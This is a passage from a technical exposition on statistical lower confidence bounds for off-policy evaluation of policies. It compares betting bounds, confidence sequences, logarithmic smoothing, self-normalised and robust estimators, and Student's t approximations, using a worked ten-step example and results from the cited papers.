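We therefore reject m if the wealth is at least 1/δ. Raising m lowers every factor, so the rejected values of m form an interval starting at zero. The lower confidence bound is the value of m at which the wealth falls to 1/δ. This bound can exceed μ only if the test rejects μ, which happens with probability at most δ.

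The proof uses neither an upper limit on X nor its variance, so the bound holds for continuous actions with unbounded weights. An upper bound on μ would use the factor 1 − λ(X − m), which a single large X could make negative.

To test the baseline m = 0.5 in the ten-step example with λ = 0.04, we add the logarithms of the thousand factors, which is easier than multiplying them.

| Right moves | Factor | Trajectories per 1,000 | Contribution to log wealth |
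|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.38 | 1.0 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 1.97 | 9.8 | 6.62 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 43.9 | 8.01 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 117.2 | 3.25 |
| 6 or fewer | 0.98 to 0.99 | 828.1 | −13.95 |

The total is 5.57, so the wealth is about 263. This is well above the required 20, so the evaluation policy passes the safety test. Raising m until the wealth falls to 20 gives a lower bound of 0.56.

The logarithm limits the influence of large values of X, as a threshold would. The perfect trajectory accounts for 61% of the second moment of X but only 8% of the gains in log wealth. If a data set has no perfect trajectory and is otherwise typical, the bound falls only from 0.56 to 0.52. The sample here is idealised, so its log wealth is exactly 1,000 times the expected growth per trajectory. In real data sets, the bound would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the average.

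The unexpected Bernstein bound, which gave 0.46, comes from the same argument with 1 + y replaced by the smaller quantity exp(y − y²/2). Keeping 1 + y raises the bound by 0.1.

Betting also makes it easy to combine data of unequal quality, because each behaviour policy can have its own λ. In the earlier example with 100 extra runs of the evaluation policy, a bet of λ = 1.25 on the new runs gives a lower bound of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for empirical Bernstein. The old trajectories, which lowered the empirical Bernstein bound, can add almost nothing to the betting bound, but a very small bet on them does no harm.

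### What it costs to choose λ

The value 0.04 is close to the best possible here. An analyst wouldn't know that in advance, but the bound isn't very sensitive to λ. Halving λ gives a bound of 0.54, and doubling it gives 0.53.

One safe way to hedge is to divide the starting wealth among several values of λ and add up the results. The total still has mean at most 1 if the sceptic is right. Splitting the starting wealth equally among 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 gives a bound of 0.54. With five equal bets, the log of the total wealth is never more than ln 5 ≈ 1.6 below what the best single λ would have given.

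A gambler can also choose each λ from the trajectories seen so far. Given the past, the next factor still has mean at most 1, so the same argument applies. The early bets are poor because they are based on few trajectories, so the gambler makes little from the largest returns if they arrive early.

For independent data and a fixed sample size, we can look at all the data and use the λ that gives the highest final wealth, and that wealth still reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This needs its own proof because the maximum over many bets can have a mean above 1 even when each bet does not. Wang and Zhao conjectured the result in 2003 for identically distributed data, and Gaffke extended the conjecture to all independent data. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) proved both versions.

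Ming and colleagues bound the wealth from the best bet by a larger quantity that is easier to control. They divide every observation by m and then, for each k, average the product of the observations over all groups of k observations. The wealth from any fixed λ is a weighted average of these averages, so it can't exceed the largest of them. They then prove a version of Markov's inequality for that largest average.

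In the ten-step example, the best λ in hindsight is about 0.036, which gives a bound of 0.565, barely higher than the bound with λ = 0.04. The theorem is useful because it removes the need to guess λ. Gaffke's bound is never lower than this one when both use the same data.

The theorem fails when later data may depend on earlier data, and *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* gives a small counterexample. The first value is 0 or 2 with equal probability. If it is 2, the second value is 1. If it is 0, the second value is 8 with probability 1/8 and otherwise 0. Both values have mean 1 given what came before, so the hypothesis that the mean is at most 1 is true. A gambler who chooses λ in hindsight can at least double the starting wealth after the pair (2, 1), with λ = 1, and after (0, 8), with λ = 3/7. One of these pairs occurs with probability 9/16, which exceeds the theorem's limit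 of 1/2 for reaching a wealth of 2. Off-policy data can have this kind of dependence if someone adjusts the behaviour policy in response to earlier returns.

### Empirical likelihood

The payoff of the best bet in hindsight is also a likelihood ratio. Empirical likelihood assigns a probability to each observed value and measures how likely the sample is under those probabilities. With no restriction, the likelihood is highest when each of the n observations has probability 1/n. If the mean may be at most m, the best distribution must move probability away from the large values, which makes the sample less likely. The ratio of the unrestricted likelihood to the restricted one measures the evidence against m.

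*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) restates a result of Wang and Zhao that this ratio equals 1 divided by the wealth from the best λ. The usual way to calibrate empirical likelihood relies on large samples. Zhu and Duchi and, independently, Ming and colleagues prove by different methods that, for non-negative data, the analyst can reject m when the ratio is at most δ, at any sample size.

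Zhu and Duchi also find that the likelihood ratio is not the most powerful test in large samples, and they construct a second test that is. It generalises the exact test for a coin's probability of heads to arbitrary non-negative values. For the sample 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the hypothesis that the mean is at most 1, the likelihood ratio gives a p-value of 0.00077 and the new test gives 0.00091. For six zeros and two fives, the likelihood ratio gives 0.94 and the new test gives 0.50. Taking the smaller of two p-values normally inflates the error rate, but they prove that it does not for this pair of tests.

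In the ten-step example, the new test gives a lower bound of about 0.59, between the best bet and Gaffke's bound. Gaffke's p-values for the two small samples are also 0.00077 and 0.50, matching the better test in each case. Zhu and Duchi's tests have the advantage that their proof allows some dependence between observations. The proof requires each observation to have a mean of at most m given all the others, while the theorem for Gaffke's bound requires full independence.

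### A second bet on the weights

So far the bets have treated X as an arbitrary non-negative variable. Off-policy data contain more information, because the weight W of each trajectory is known separately and has mean 1 under the support condition. A gambler can use this by multiplying the wealth by

1 + λ(X − m) + γ(W − 1)

The extra term has mean zero, so the proof still holds as long as the factor cannot become negative. With a negative γ, the second bet hedges the first. If the sample happens to contain too many large weights, the first bet wins too much and the second loses part of those winnings, which permits a higher bound on average.

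The restriction on γ makes the bound depend on the range again. The factor must not be negative for a trajectory with the largest possible weight and a return of 0, so γ can't be much below −1/110 in the example. With λ = 0.03 and γ = −0.009, the bound is 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the best single bet. For trajectories of a hundred steps, the largest weight is so big that any permitted negative γ would be too small to have an effect.

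The second bet also removes the protection against actions that the old policy never took. If the support condition fails, W has a mean below 1, so a negative γ wins money on average and the bound may exceed the true performance.

Empirical likelihood can be extended in the same way, by requiring that in the reweighted sample the importance weights average 1 and the returns have a mean of at most m. The theorems about choosing λ in hindsight cover only a single bet, so an exact bound with two bets still needs values fixed in advance or chosen from earlier data.

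The table compares these bounds on the idealised sample of 1,000 trajectories at δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Required besides the data | Lower bound | Trajectories needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, one-sided | A single behaviour policy | 0.30 | 19,500 |
| Five bets sharing the wealth | Five values of λ | 0.54 | 650 |
| One bet, λ = 0.04 | A good guess for λ | 0.56 | 540 |
| Best bet in hindsight | A fixed sample size | 0.57 | 490 |
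| Gaffke | A fixed sample size | 0.62 | 260 |
| Bets on returns and weights | Good guesses for λ and γ, largest weight, support condition | 0.63 | 440 |

### Bounds that hold at every stopping time

If λ is fixed in advance or chosen only from earlier data, and the sceptic is right, then by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ, at any sample size, is at most δ. The proof considers a gambler who stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping is allowed because λ = 0 is an allowed bet, so the final wealth still has mean at most 1. The final wealth is at least 1/δ exactly when the wealth reached that level at some point, and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most δ.

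Computing the bound after every trajectory therefore gives a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. An analyst can watch the bound as the data come in, stop as soon as it passes the baseline, or extend an experiment that ended without a clear answer. Doing any of these with Hoeffding's or Gaffke's bound would raise the error rate. In the ten-step example with λ = 0.04, an analyst who stops when the wealth reaches 20 would need between 550 and 600 trajectories on average. If the policy's performance were 0.5 or less, the wealth would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

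Someone with a fixed set of old records gains little from this and would do better with Gaffke's bound. The advantage is larger while data collection continues, especially if the behaviour policy changes during it. Each trajectory's weight then uses the action probabilities that applied when it was collected. Given the past, every weighted return still has the evaluation policy's performance as its mean, which is enough for the betting argument to hold.

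Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas introduced confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation in 2021, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues later treated anytime-valid off-policy inference more broadly. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) applies the idea to comparisons between two systems, such as AI models tested on several kinds of task. The evaluator wants the average difference in performance over a target mixture of tasks, but may sample from a different mixture and change it as results arrive. The method weights each observed difference by the task's share in the target mixture divided by its current sampling probability. A single confidence sequence for the weighted differences then covers the average over the target mixture.

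The alternative is to keep a separate sequence for each kind of task and add them up. Hait shows that, in a symmetric case with J kinds of task, this makes the interval at least √J times as wide, so separate sequences are worthwhile only if someone needs the separate results. The differences in this application lie between −1 and 1 and can be negative, so their range matters again. Hait warns that a sampling plan with low variance may still widen the sequence if it gives some task a very large weight.

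### Bounds on the whole distribution of returns

The bounds above also extend to how often a treatment goes badly, which a doctor may care about more than its average result. An analyst can replace each return with 1 if it is at least some level g and with 0 otherwise, then weight it as before. The mean of these weighted values is the probability that the evaluation policy's return is at least g, and any lower bound for non-negative variables applies. In the ten-step example, a bet with λ = 0.03 gives a lower bound of 0.42 on the probability that the evaluation policy makes eight or more right moves. The true probability is 0.68. To cover ten levels at once, the analyst can compute each bound at δ/10.

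A confidence band around the distribution function covers every level at once. Anderson's band can't be used directly, because it describes the weighted returns and not the returns that the evaluation policy would obtain. An off-policy band starts from an estimate of the distribution of the evaluation policy's returns. At each level g, this estimate is the total weight of the trajectories with returns up to g, divided by n. It can exceed 1 when the sample contains too many large weights, and is then capped at 1.

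*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* proves bands of this kind for problems with a single decision, even when the weights are unbounded. If the new policy would take an action that the old one never took in the same situation, the method uses the worst possible reward for that action, so the band can still be used to make a cautious choice.

One band then gives bounds on many summaries of the returns. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the mean is at most the band's half-width, but the error in other summaries can be larger. The average over an extreme tenth of the outcomes, a common measure of risk, can be wrong by ten times the half-width, so a band of ±0.03 leaves an uncertainty of ±0.3. Even for the mean, a band has the same weakness as Anderson's bound, because it allows for errors of every shape at once. If only the average return matters, it is better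 to bound it directly.

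## Estimators that shrink or normalise the weights

All these bounds become tighter if the values being averaged have a shorter tail. Besides truncating the values, an analyst can change how the weights enter the estimate before applying a bound. The first method below does this without adding bias.

### Weighting each reward separately

An importance-weighted return multiplies every reward by all L action ratios, including the ratios for actions taken after the reward arrived. Later actions can't affect an earlier reward, and their ratios average 1, so leaving them out does not change the mean. Write r_t for the (discounted) reward at step t and W_t for the product of the first t ratios. The per-decision estimate, which Precup and colleagues introduced, is

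r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + … + r_L W_L

In the ten-step example, each right move earns a reward of 0.1. Per-decision weighting lowers the variance of a single trajectory's estimate from 18.7 to 2.8 and its largest possible value from 110 to 29. The empirical Bernstein bound rises from −0.52 to 0.41. The unexpected Bernstein bound, with λ fixed in advance at 0.04, remains exact and rises to 0.66, above Gaffke's bound on the ordinary weighted returns (0.62).

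The gain depends on when the rewards arrive. If the only reward comes at the last step, the per-decision estimate equals the ordinary one. With rewards at every step, the last few are multiplied by almost the full importance weight, so the variance still grows exponentially with the number of steps unless discounting offsets the growth. In the example, the discount factor would have to be below about 0.86 per step to offset it.

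### Keeping the floor at zero

Most of the exact bounds above rely on values that are never negative. Ordinary weighted returns are never negative once the returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The plain per-decision estimate may be, because it weights the raw rewards before rescaling the total, so a negative reward multiplied by a huge weight produces a large negative value.

Suppose we score the ten-step task by starting from 1 and subtracting 0.1 for every left move. The returns are the same as before, but the rewards are now penalties. After nine right moves and a final left move, the 0.1 penalty has a weight of 27.5, so the estimate is 1 − 2.75 = −1.75.

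Thomas restores the floor by subtracting the smallest possible reward, r_min, from every reward before weighting:

[ (r₁ − r_min)W₁ + … + (r_L − r_min)W_L ] / (largest return − smallest return)

Here the smallest return is the discounted return when every reward equals r_min. Each W_t has mean 1, so the shift changes the mean by a known constant, which the rescaling accounts for. Thomas proves that the protection against actions the old policy never took also holds for this estimate.

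Subtracting r_min to obtain the floor can make the estimates more variable. In the penalty version of the example, the plain estimate has a standard deviation of 0.22, because good trajectories have large weights but few penalties. Subtracting r_min turns the penalties for left moves back into rewards for right moves, and the standard deviation rises back to 1.67. The spread also increases in the gridworld. Among 500,000 trajectories, Thomas's plain per-decision values lay between about 0.80 and 1.60 and were roughly symmetrically distributed. The normalised values ranged from 0.011 to 60.5, almost as widely as the ordinary weighted returns, because much of the return comes from reaching the goal at the end.

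The plain estimate looks much better, but its long tail is on the lower side. Truncation is therefore invalid, as it is for upper bounds, and the bound has to use the full range. With ten steps, the range is small enough to use. Empirical Bernstein with a range of 29 gives a bound of 0.53 for the plain estimate, compared with 0.41 for the normalised one. With a hundred steps, the range would be about 7 × 10¹⁸, and in Thomas's gridworld the plain estimate could in theory be as low as −10⁵⁸.

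### Logarithmic smoothing

The remaining methods introduce some bias to shorten the tail. As with truncation, this bias can loosen a lower bound but can't make it wrong, provided that the method only replaces X with values between 0 and X.

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, looked for the replacement that gives the tightest bound. They first derived a family of bounds that use the empirical moments of the shrunken values up to some order. With two moments, the best choice is to truncate X at 1/λ, which gives about 0.50 in the ten-step example. With all moments, the bound leads to a smooth replacement:

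Y = ln(1 + λX) / λ

Small values hardly change, while large ones grow only logarithmically. The proof of the bound is short. The product of the terms 1 + λXᵢ has mean (1 + λμ)ⁿ, which is at most exp(nλμ), so by Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ (average of Y) − ln(1/δ) / (λn)

Keeping (1 + λμ)ⁿ instead of the exponential slightly raises the logarithmic smoothing bound and makes it identical to the betting bound with a single fixed bet. Dividing each 1 + λXᵢ by 1 + λm gives the gambler's factor for testing the mean m, with a bet of λ/(1 + λm).

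Like the other betting bounds, it needs no limit on the range or variance of X. Its tightness depends on the mean of X²/(1 + λX), which is always finite and smaller than the second moment. In their evaluation experiments, Sakhi and colleagues use λ = 1/√n, which can be set without looking at the data. In the ten-step example, this choice gives a mean of 7.3, compared with a second moment of 19.3. The resulting lower bound is 0.56, about as good as the one from the best bet in hindsight.

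In other problems, a poor choice of λ can make the bound much looser. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* avoids choosing λ by spreading the starting wealth over every possible bet, as in Cover's universal portfolio. The final wealth is then at least the best single bet's final wealth divided by √(π(n + 1)). For 1,000 trajectories, log wealth can be up to 4.0 lower than the best bet's, a larger gap than the log wealth of 3.0 needed to reject a hypothesis at δ = 0.05. The bound in the ten-step example would still be at least 0.48.

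The same paper proposes "freezing" for learning a policy rather than testing one. Freezing sets very large weighted rewards to zero. It worked best with small data sets, where the lower variance outweighed the extra bias.

### Implicit exploration

An older method adds a constant γ to the behaviour policy's probability in the denominator. For a single decision with action a in state s, the weighted return becomes

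p(a|s) G / ( q(a|s) + γ )

Implicit exploration uses the weight p(a|s)/(q(a|s) + γ), where p is the new policy and q is the behaviour policy. It gets its name because adding γ has an effect similar to having a behaviour policy that explored a little more. No weight can exceed 1/γ. In *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023) bound overestimation and underestimation separately. The average weighted return exceeds the new policy's performance by more than ln(1/δ)/(2γn) with probability at most δ, without any condition on the moments of the weights. The bound on underestimation has an extra term, 2γC, where C is the average over states of the sum of p(a|s)G/(q(a|s) + γ) over all actions. C is large when the behaviour policy rarely took the new policy's rewarding actions, but it never exceeds 1/γ.

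Gabbianelli and colleagues advise against two-sided inequalities for importance-weighted estimates whenever rewards are positive, because the extreme values are all on the upper side. They tested policy learning on a data set of a million entries describing letters, with rewards for choosing the right letter. Some behaviour policies gave some actions probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Implicit exploration performed well for most values of γ, as did a version that replaces probabilities below γ with γ. A competing method that subtracts an explicit penalty for poor coverage was very sensitive to its tuning.

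Logarithmic smoothing with λ = 2γ always gives a bound at least as tight as implicit exploration does. The implicit-exploration value is at most X/(1 + γX), because p(a|s)G is at most 1, and X/(1 + γX) is at most ln(1 + 2γX)/(2γ). The first inequality is very loose when the new policy spreads its probability over many actions.

An extreme case is treating a whole trajectory as a single choice. The ten moves in the example become one choice among 1,024 sequences, each with probability 1/1,024 under the behaviour policy. Adding γ then shrinks large and small weights by the same factor. The penalty exceeds the estimate for every γ, so the bound never rises above zero.

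The two methods are much closer when there is only a single decision. Sakhi and colleagues compared them on a chess-endgame data set called kropt, converted into a problem with one decision per record. The table shows the gap between the bound and the true performance as a share of the true performance.

| Logged decisions | Truncated weights with empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
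|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.213 |
| 4,096 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

They also used the bounds to choose among four policies in 110 scenarios drawn from 11 data sets. Choosing by a bound never led to a policy worse than the behaviour policy, while choosing by an ordinary or self-normalised estimate sometimes did.

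### Power means

Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021), in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace each weight W with a power mean of W and 1:

[ (1 − λ)Wˢ + λ ]^(1/s)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1. With s = −1 this is a harmonic mean, W/(1 − λ + λW), which stays below 1/λ. The corrected weight is also a smooth function of the evaluation policy's probabilities, so a learning algorithm can follow its gradient everywhere, which it cannot do with truncated weights.

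If the weights have a finite second moment d₂ and λ is suitably tuned, the error is at most a constant times √(d₂ ln(1/δ)/n) with high probability. Statisticians call this rate subgaussian because the error depends on δ as it would for normally distributed data. The bound for the plain average has √(1/δ) in place of √ln(1/δ), as in Cantelli's inequality. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) prove in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting* that the subgaussian rate matches a lower limit on the achievable error, and they allow λ to be tuned from the data.

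A power mean pulls weights towards 1 rather than 0, so it raises the weights below 1. If the trajectories with small weights have high returns, the estimate can be too high on average, and the argument that the bias is harmless fails. The harmonic version replaces a weight W with W/(1 − λ + λW), which raises it by at most λ/(4(1 − λ)), or about 0.01 at λ = 0.04. An analyst who wants an exact lower bound can subtract this amount.

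The table shows the effect of both corrections in the ten-step example at λ = 0.04.

| Right moves | Weighted return X | Logarithmic smoothing | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 109.95 | 42.2 | 20.5 |
| 9 | 24.74 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 5.50 | 4.97 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.264 |
| Mean over all trajectories | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

### The log-sum-exponential estimator

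The estimators so far transform each trajectory separately and then take an average. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, transform the whole sample at once:

(1/λ) × ln( average of exp(λX) ), with λ < 0

A very large X makes exp(λX) almost zero, so it hardly matters whether X is a hundred or a billion. By Jensen's inequality, the estimate never exceeds the plain average.

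The theory requires a finite moment of order 1 + ε for some ε between 0 and 1, so the variance may be infinite. If λ shrinks at the right rate, the performance lost by choosing a policy with this estimator falls like n^(−ε/(1+ε)). This rate is the usual 1/√n when ε = 1 and slower otherwise. To compute the bound, the analyst would have to know an upper limit on the moment.

In one test, both policies drew actions from normal distributions with the same variance, and the reward was exp(αx²) for action x. At α = 1.4, the weighted rewards have moments only up to order 1.43, and the true performance is 5.9. Over 10,000 data sets of 1,000 draws, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the log-sum-exponential estimator, 0.78 for logarithmic smoothing, 1.8 for implicit exploration, 134 for truncated weights and 165 for the power mean. The weights have a second moment of only 2.7, so almost all of the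 tail comes from the rewards, which put methods that correct only the weights at a disadvantage. The ranking may well differ for returns between 0 and 1.

Behnamnia and colleagues also estimated the mean of a Pareto distribution with infinite variance. With ten draws, the estimator cut the mean squared error from 1.54 to 0.13. The figures for larger samples look wrong, because the reported variance falls only fourfold between 10 and 10,000 draws, when it should fall roughly a thousandfold if the draws are independent.

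An exact lower bound requires no known moments, because exp(λX) lies between 0 and 1 and its mean is easy to bound. With λ = −0.04, the estimate in the ten-step example is 0.61, and a well-chosen bet on 1 − exp(λX) gives a lower bound of 0.47. Logarithmic smoothing gives 0.56 because it shrinks the large values only once.

### The self-normalised estimate

The weights average 1 in theory but not in any particular sample. The self-normalised estimate corrects for this by dividing by their actual total:

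(W₁G₁ + … + WₙGₙ) / (W₁ + … + Wₙ)

The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the observed returns, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If a data set contains too many large weights, they inflate both the numerator and the denominator. In the ten-step example with 1,000 trajectories, the self-normalised estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.023, compared with 0.137 for the ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

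Normalising the weights introduces a bias whose direction depends on the policies. With one trajectory the estimate is G₁, so its expected value is the behaviour policy's performance, as in Thomas's gridworld. As the sample grows, the total weight divided by n approaches 1 and the bias disappears. In the ten-step example, the bias is only about −0.003 at 1,000 trajectories.

When the policies differ a lot, this takes far more data than anyone has. If the example ran for a hundred steps, the few trajectories with the most right moves would dominate a sample of 1,000, and the estimate would be around 0.65 instead of 0.8. An underestimate is safe for a lower bound, but for an evaluation policy that goes right with probability 0.2, the estimate would be around 0.35, well above the true 0.2. The bias pulls a bad policy's estimate up towards the behaviour policy's performance, so a bound built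 on this estimate must correct for it.

The same normalisation works with per-decision weights. Thomas divides the weighted rewards at each step by the total weight at that step, then sums the results over the steps. An earlier version divided by the total weight over all steps, and Thomas shows that it converges to the wrong value. If the two policies are identical and there is no discounting, the earlier version estimates the average reward per step rather than the average return.

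### A lower bound for the self-normalised estimate

Every trajectory affects the denominator, so the shares of the total weight are not independent and the proofs of Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities don't apply. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an argument based on the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of any function of independent data in terms of how much the function changes when one data point is replaced by a fresh draw.

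Replacing record k, with weight W_k, by a new one with weight W′_k changes the estimate by at most

W_k / (old total weight) + W′_k / (new total weight)

Both terms are shares of a total, so neither exceeds 1, even if the weights have infinite variance. Let V be the sum of the squares of these changes, averaged over the fresh draws and the records after k, and let U be the mean of V. With x = ln(2/δ), the estimate exceeds its own mean by more than ε with probability at most δ/2, where

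ε = √( 2(V + U) × (x + ½ ln(1 + V/U)) )

This covers the random error but not the bias. Kuzborskij and colleagues assume that exactly one action in each state earns a reward of 1 and that all others earn 0. The weight of the rewarded action in a given state is then a fixed number, which makes it possible to bound the mean of the estimate. The correction is a factor B of at most 1, computed from how far the total weight might fall below n when one record is left out. A last term allows for the random choice of states, and the full bound is

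performance ≥ B × (estimate − ε) − √( x/(2n) )

with negative values replaced by zero. The original proof contained a mistake in the bias step, which the current version corrects without any change to the experimental results.

Computing V, U and B requires drawing fresh weights for the recorded states. That is easy when there is one decision per record and both policies are known. For trajectories, a different action would have led to different states, so drawing fresh weights would require a model of the environment. Kuzborskij and colleagues leave that case to future work.

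In a synthetic problem with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, their bound was tighter than three alternatives for allowed error rates δ up to 0.1. One alternative applied Chebyshev's inequality to the self-normalised estimate, and another combined implicit exploration with empirical Bernstein. All four bounds were conservative, with no errors in 100 repetitions. An approximate empirical-likelihood bound was much closer to the true value, but its error rate exceeded δ when δ was small.

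They then used the bounds to choose among three policies, one of them ideal. With 5,000 records, they chose the best policy every time using their own bound, for an average reward of 1.00. The policies chosen using implicit exploration with empirical Bernstein averaged 0.71, and those chosen using the empirical-likelihood estimate averaged 0.84.

Later results are less favourable. In the kropt comparison above, Sakhi and colleagues found that this bound was uninformative at 256 records, with a relative gap of 1.000. At 16,384 records, the gap was 0.257, compared with 0.035 for logarithmic smoothing. Their rewards included random noise, so the assumption of a single rewarded action did not hold there either.

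The ten-step example suggests why the bound is loose. Its returns break the reward assumption, but we can still calculate ε because the states play no role. With 1,000 trajectories, ε is about 0.86, which is more than the estimate, although the estimate's standard deviation is only 0.023. The Efron–Stein step allows for a return changing from 0 to 1 whenever a record is replaced, but the returns with large weights are all close to 0.8 or above. It would take over 9,000 trajectories for the lower bound to reach the baseline of 0.5.

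### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

Median-of-means, an estimator from robust statistics for heavy-tailed data, splits the sample into K blocks, averages each block and reports the median of the averages. A few enormous values can distort only the averages of the blocks that contain them. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to off-policy evaluation, including importance-weighted estimates. With K = 8 ln(2/δ) blocks, rounded up, the error grows at the same slow rate as the power mean's when δ shrinks, and this requires only a finite moment of some order above 1.

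The guarantee contains a constant that depends on the unknown moment. When the variance σ² is finite, we can derive the constant from Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that the average of a block of n/K values is more than 2σ√(K/n) too high with probability at most 1/4. The median of the block averages is that much too high only if at least half of them are, which is very unlikely for large K. At δ = 0.05 there are 30 blocks of about 33 trajectories. In the ten-step example the median is typically around 0.55, because most blocks contain no trajectory with nine or ten right moves. The margin is 2 × 4.3 × √0.03, or about 1.5, so the lower bound is negative even if we know σ.

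Zhu and colleagues suggest a simpler lower bound, a low quantile of the block estimates, provided that each estimate is unbiased. Unbiasedness doesn't make this bound reliable in general, because an estimate can exceed its mean 99% of the time and fall far below it otherwise. Weighted returns are skewed the other way, so the bound is less risky here, but this doesn't prove a limit on its error rate.

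Catoni's estimator replaces the average with the value θ at which the sum of ψ(α(Xᵢ − θ)) is zero. The function ψ is nearly linear near zero and grows only logarithmically further out, so large deviations count for less. The estimator's margin of error is close to σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), or about 0.33 in the example, which is similar to the main penalty in Bernstein's inequality. Like that inequality, the estimator requires an upper bound on the variance, which is used to set α and calculate the margin.

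As with Cantelli's inequality, the weights' second moment can supply that limit if it depends only on the policies. Otherwise, logarithmic smoothing has an advantage over these estimators, because a wrong guess about the variance leads to a poor λ and a looser bound, but the bound is still valid.

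## Student's t as an approximate lower bound

The bound from Student's t uses the sample variance V as if it were reliable and treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed:

μ ≥ X̄ − t √(V/n)

Here t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 1.65 for 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05. The bound doesn't require choosing a range, threshold or bet. In the ten-step example the penalty is 1.65 × 4.32/√1,000 = 0.225, so the lower bound is 0.575. This exceeds the baseline of 0.5, which none of the bounds based on the range and the variance did. About 560 trajectories would be enough to reach the baseline.

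The error rate is exactly δ if the weighted returns are independent draws from one normal distribution. Weighted returns can't be negative, so they are never normally distributed, and the bound instead relies on their average being close to normal.

### How large a sample has to be

By the central limit theorem, the average of n samples from a fixed distribution with finite variance approaches a normal distribution as n grows, but the theorem doesn't specify how large n must be. Thomas mentions the common rule that 30 observations are enough and considers normality quite reasonable with thousands or hundreds of thousands of trajectories.

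No single number of trajectories is enough for every distribution. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 0.999 and we evaluate it on its own data, so every weight is 1. In 37% of data sets with 1,000 trajectories, there are no failures. The sample variance is then zero and the lower bound is 1, which is too high. As failures become rarer, the share of data sets with this error approaches 100%. Romano (2004), in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems*, uses Bahadur and Savage's theorem to show more generally that, for most non-parametric models, the worst-case error rate of the t-test is 1 at every sample size. The approximation can fail even when the variance and range are limited. Novak (2020), in *On the T-test*, shows that for any threshold and sample size, there is a bounded variable with mean 0 and variance 1 for which the normal approximation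 misjudges the probability of exceeding the threshold by about a quarter or more.

Müller (2020) explains in *A More Robust t-Test* that heavy tails cause problems for the t-test because the average may be far from normally distributed and the sample variance may be far from the true variance. Metelli and colleagues reject Student's t for off-policy evaluation partly because the variance estimate, which also comes from weighted data, may be inaccurate.

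The t approximation improves slowly with more data when the variance is barely finite. For a power-law tail with index k below 1/3, its error shrinks like 1/√n, so four times the data halves it. Müller shows that for k between 1/3 and 1/2, the error shrinks no faster than n^(1 − 1/(2k)). At that rate, halving the error when k = 0.45 takes about 500 times the data. Importance weights have roughly this tail index when both policies are normal and the evaluation policy's standard deviation is 35% larger than the behaviour policy's.

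If the variance is infinite, more data may not help. Giné, Götze and Mason (1997), in *When is the Student t-statistic asymptotically standard normal?*, prove that the t statistic, (X̄ − μ)/√(V/n), becomes standard normal if and only if sums of the data, suitably centred and scaled, do. This happens in some borderline cases with k = 1/2, but not for any larger k. *PPML and Heavy-Tailed Trade and Factor Flows* (2026) shows that, in regressions on trade data with k above 1/2, the estimated variance grows without limit but the t statistic doesn't, because the error in the estimate and the reported standard error shrink at the same rate. The t statistic converges to a distribution that isn't normal, so the error rate can stay wrong however much data there is.

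The Student's t bound may still err on the safe side, by being too low. If a sample of n returns is dominated by j enormous values, each equal to M, the average is about jM/n and its estimated standard error is about √j × M/n, so the t statistic is about √j. At δ = 0.05, the t statistic has to exceed 1.65 for the lower bound to be too high, which takes at least three such values. A single trajectory, however large its weight, raises the amount subtracted from the average by more than it raises the average.

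### The correction for skewness

The same effect appears in milder form whenever the upper tail is longer than the lower one. The usual measure of this asymmetry is the skewness γ, the mean of (X − μ)³ divided by σ³. Let z be the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. We can find the leading error in three steps.

1. Suppose the analyst knows σ. The lower bound is wrong when the average is more than z standard errors above μ. A long upper tail makes this more likely than δ, by about γ(z² − 1)φ(z)/(6√n).
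2. In practice the analyst uses the sample standard deviation, which tends to be high when the average is. When the average is z standard errors too high, the sample standard deviation is typically too high by a factor of about 1 + γz/(2√n). The average must then be a further γz²/(2√n) standard errors too high to cause an error, which lowers the error rate by about γz²φ(z)/(2√n).
3. Combining the two gives

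error rate of the lower bound ≈ δ − γ(2z² + 1)φ(z) / (6√n)

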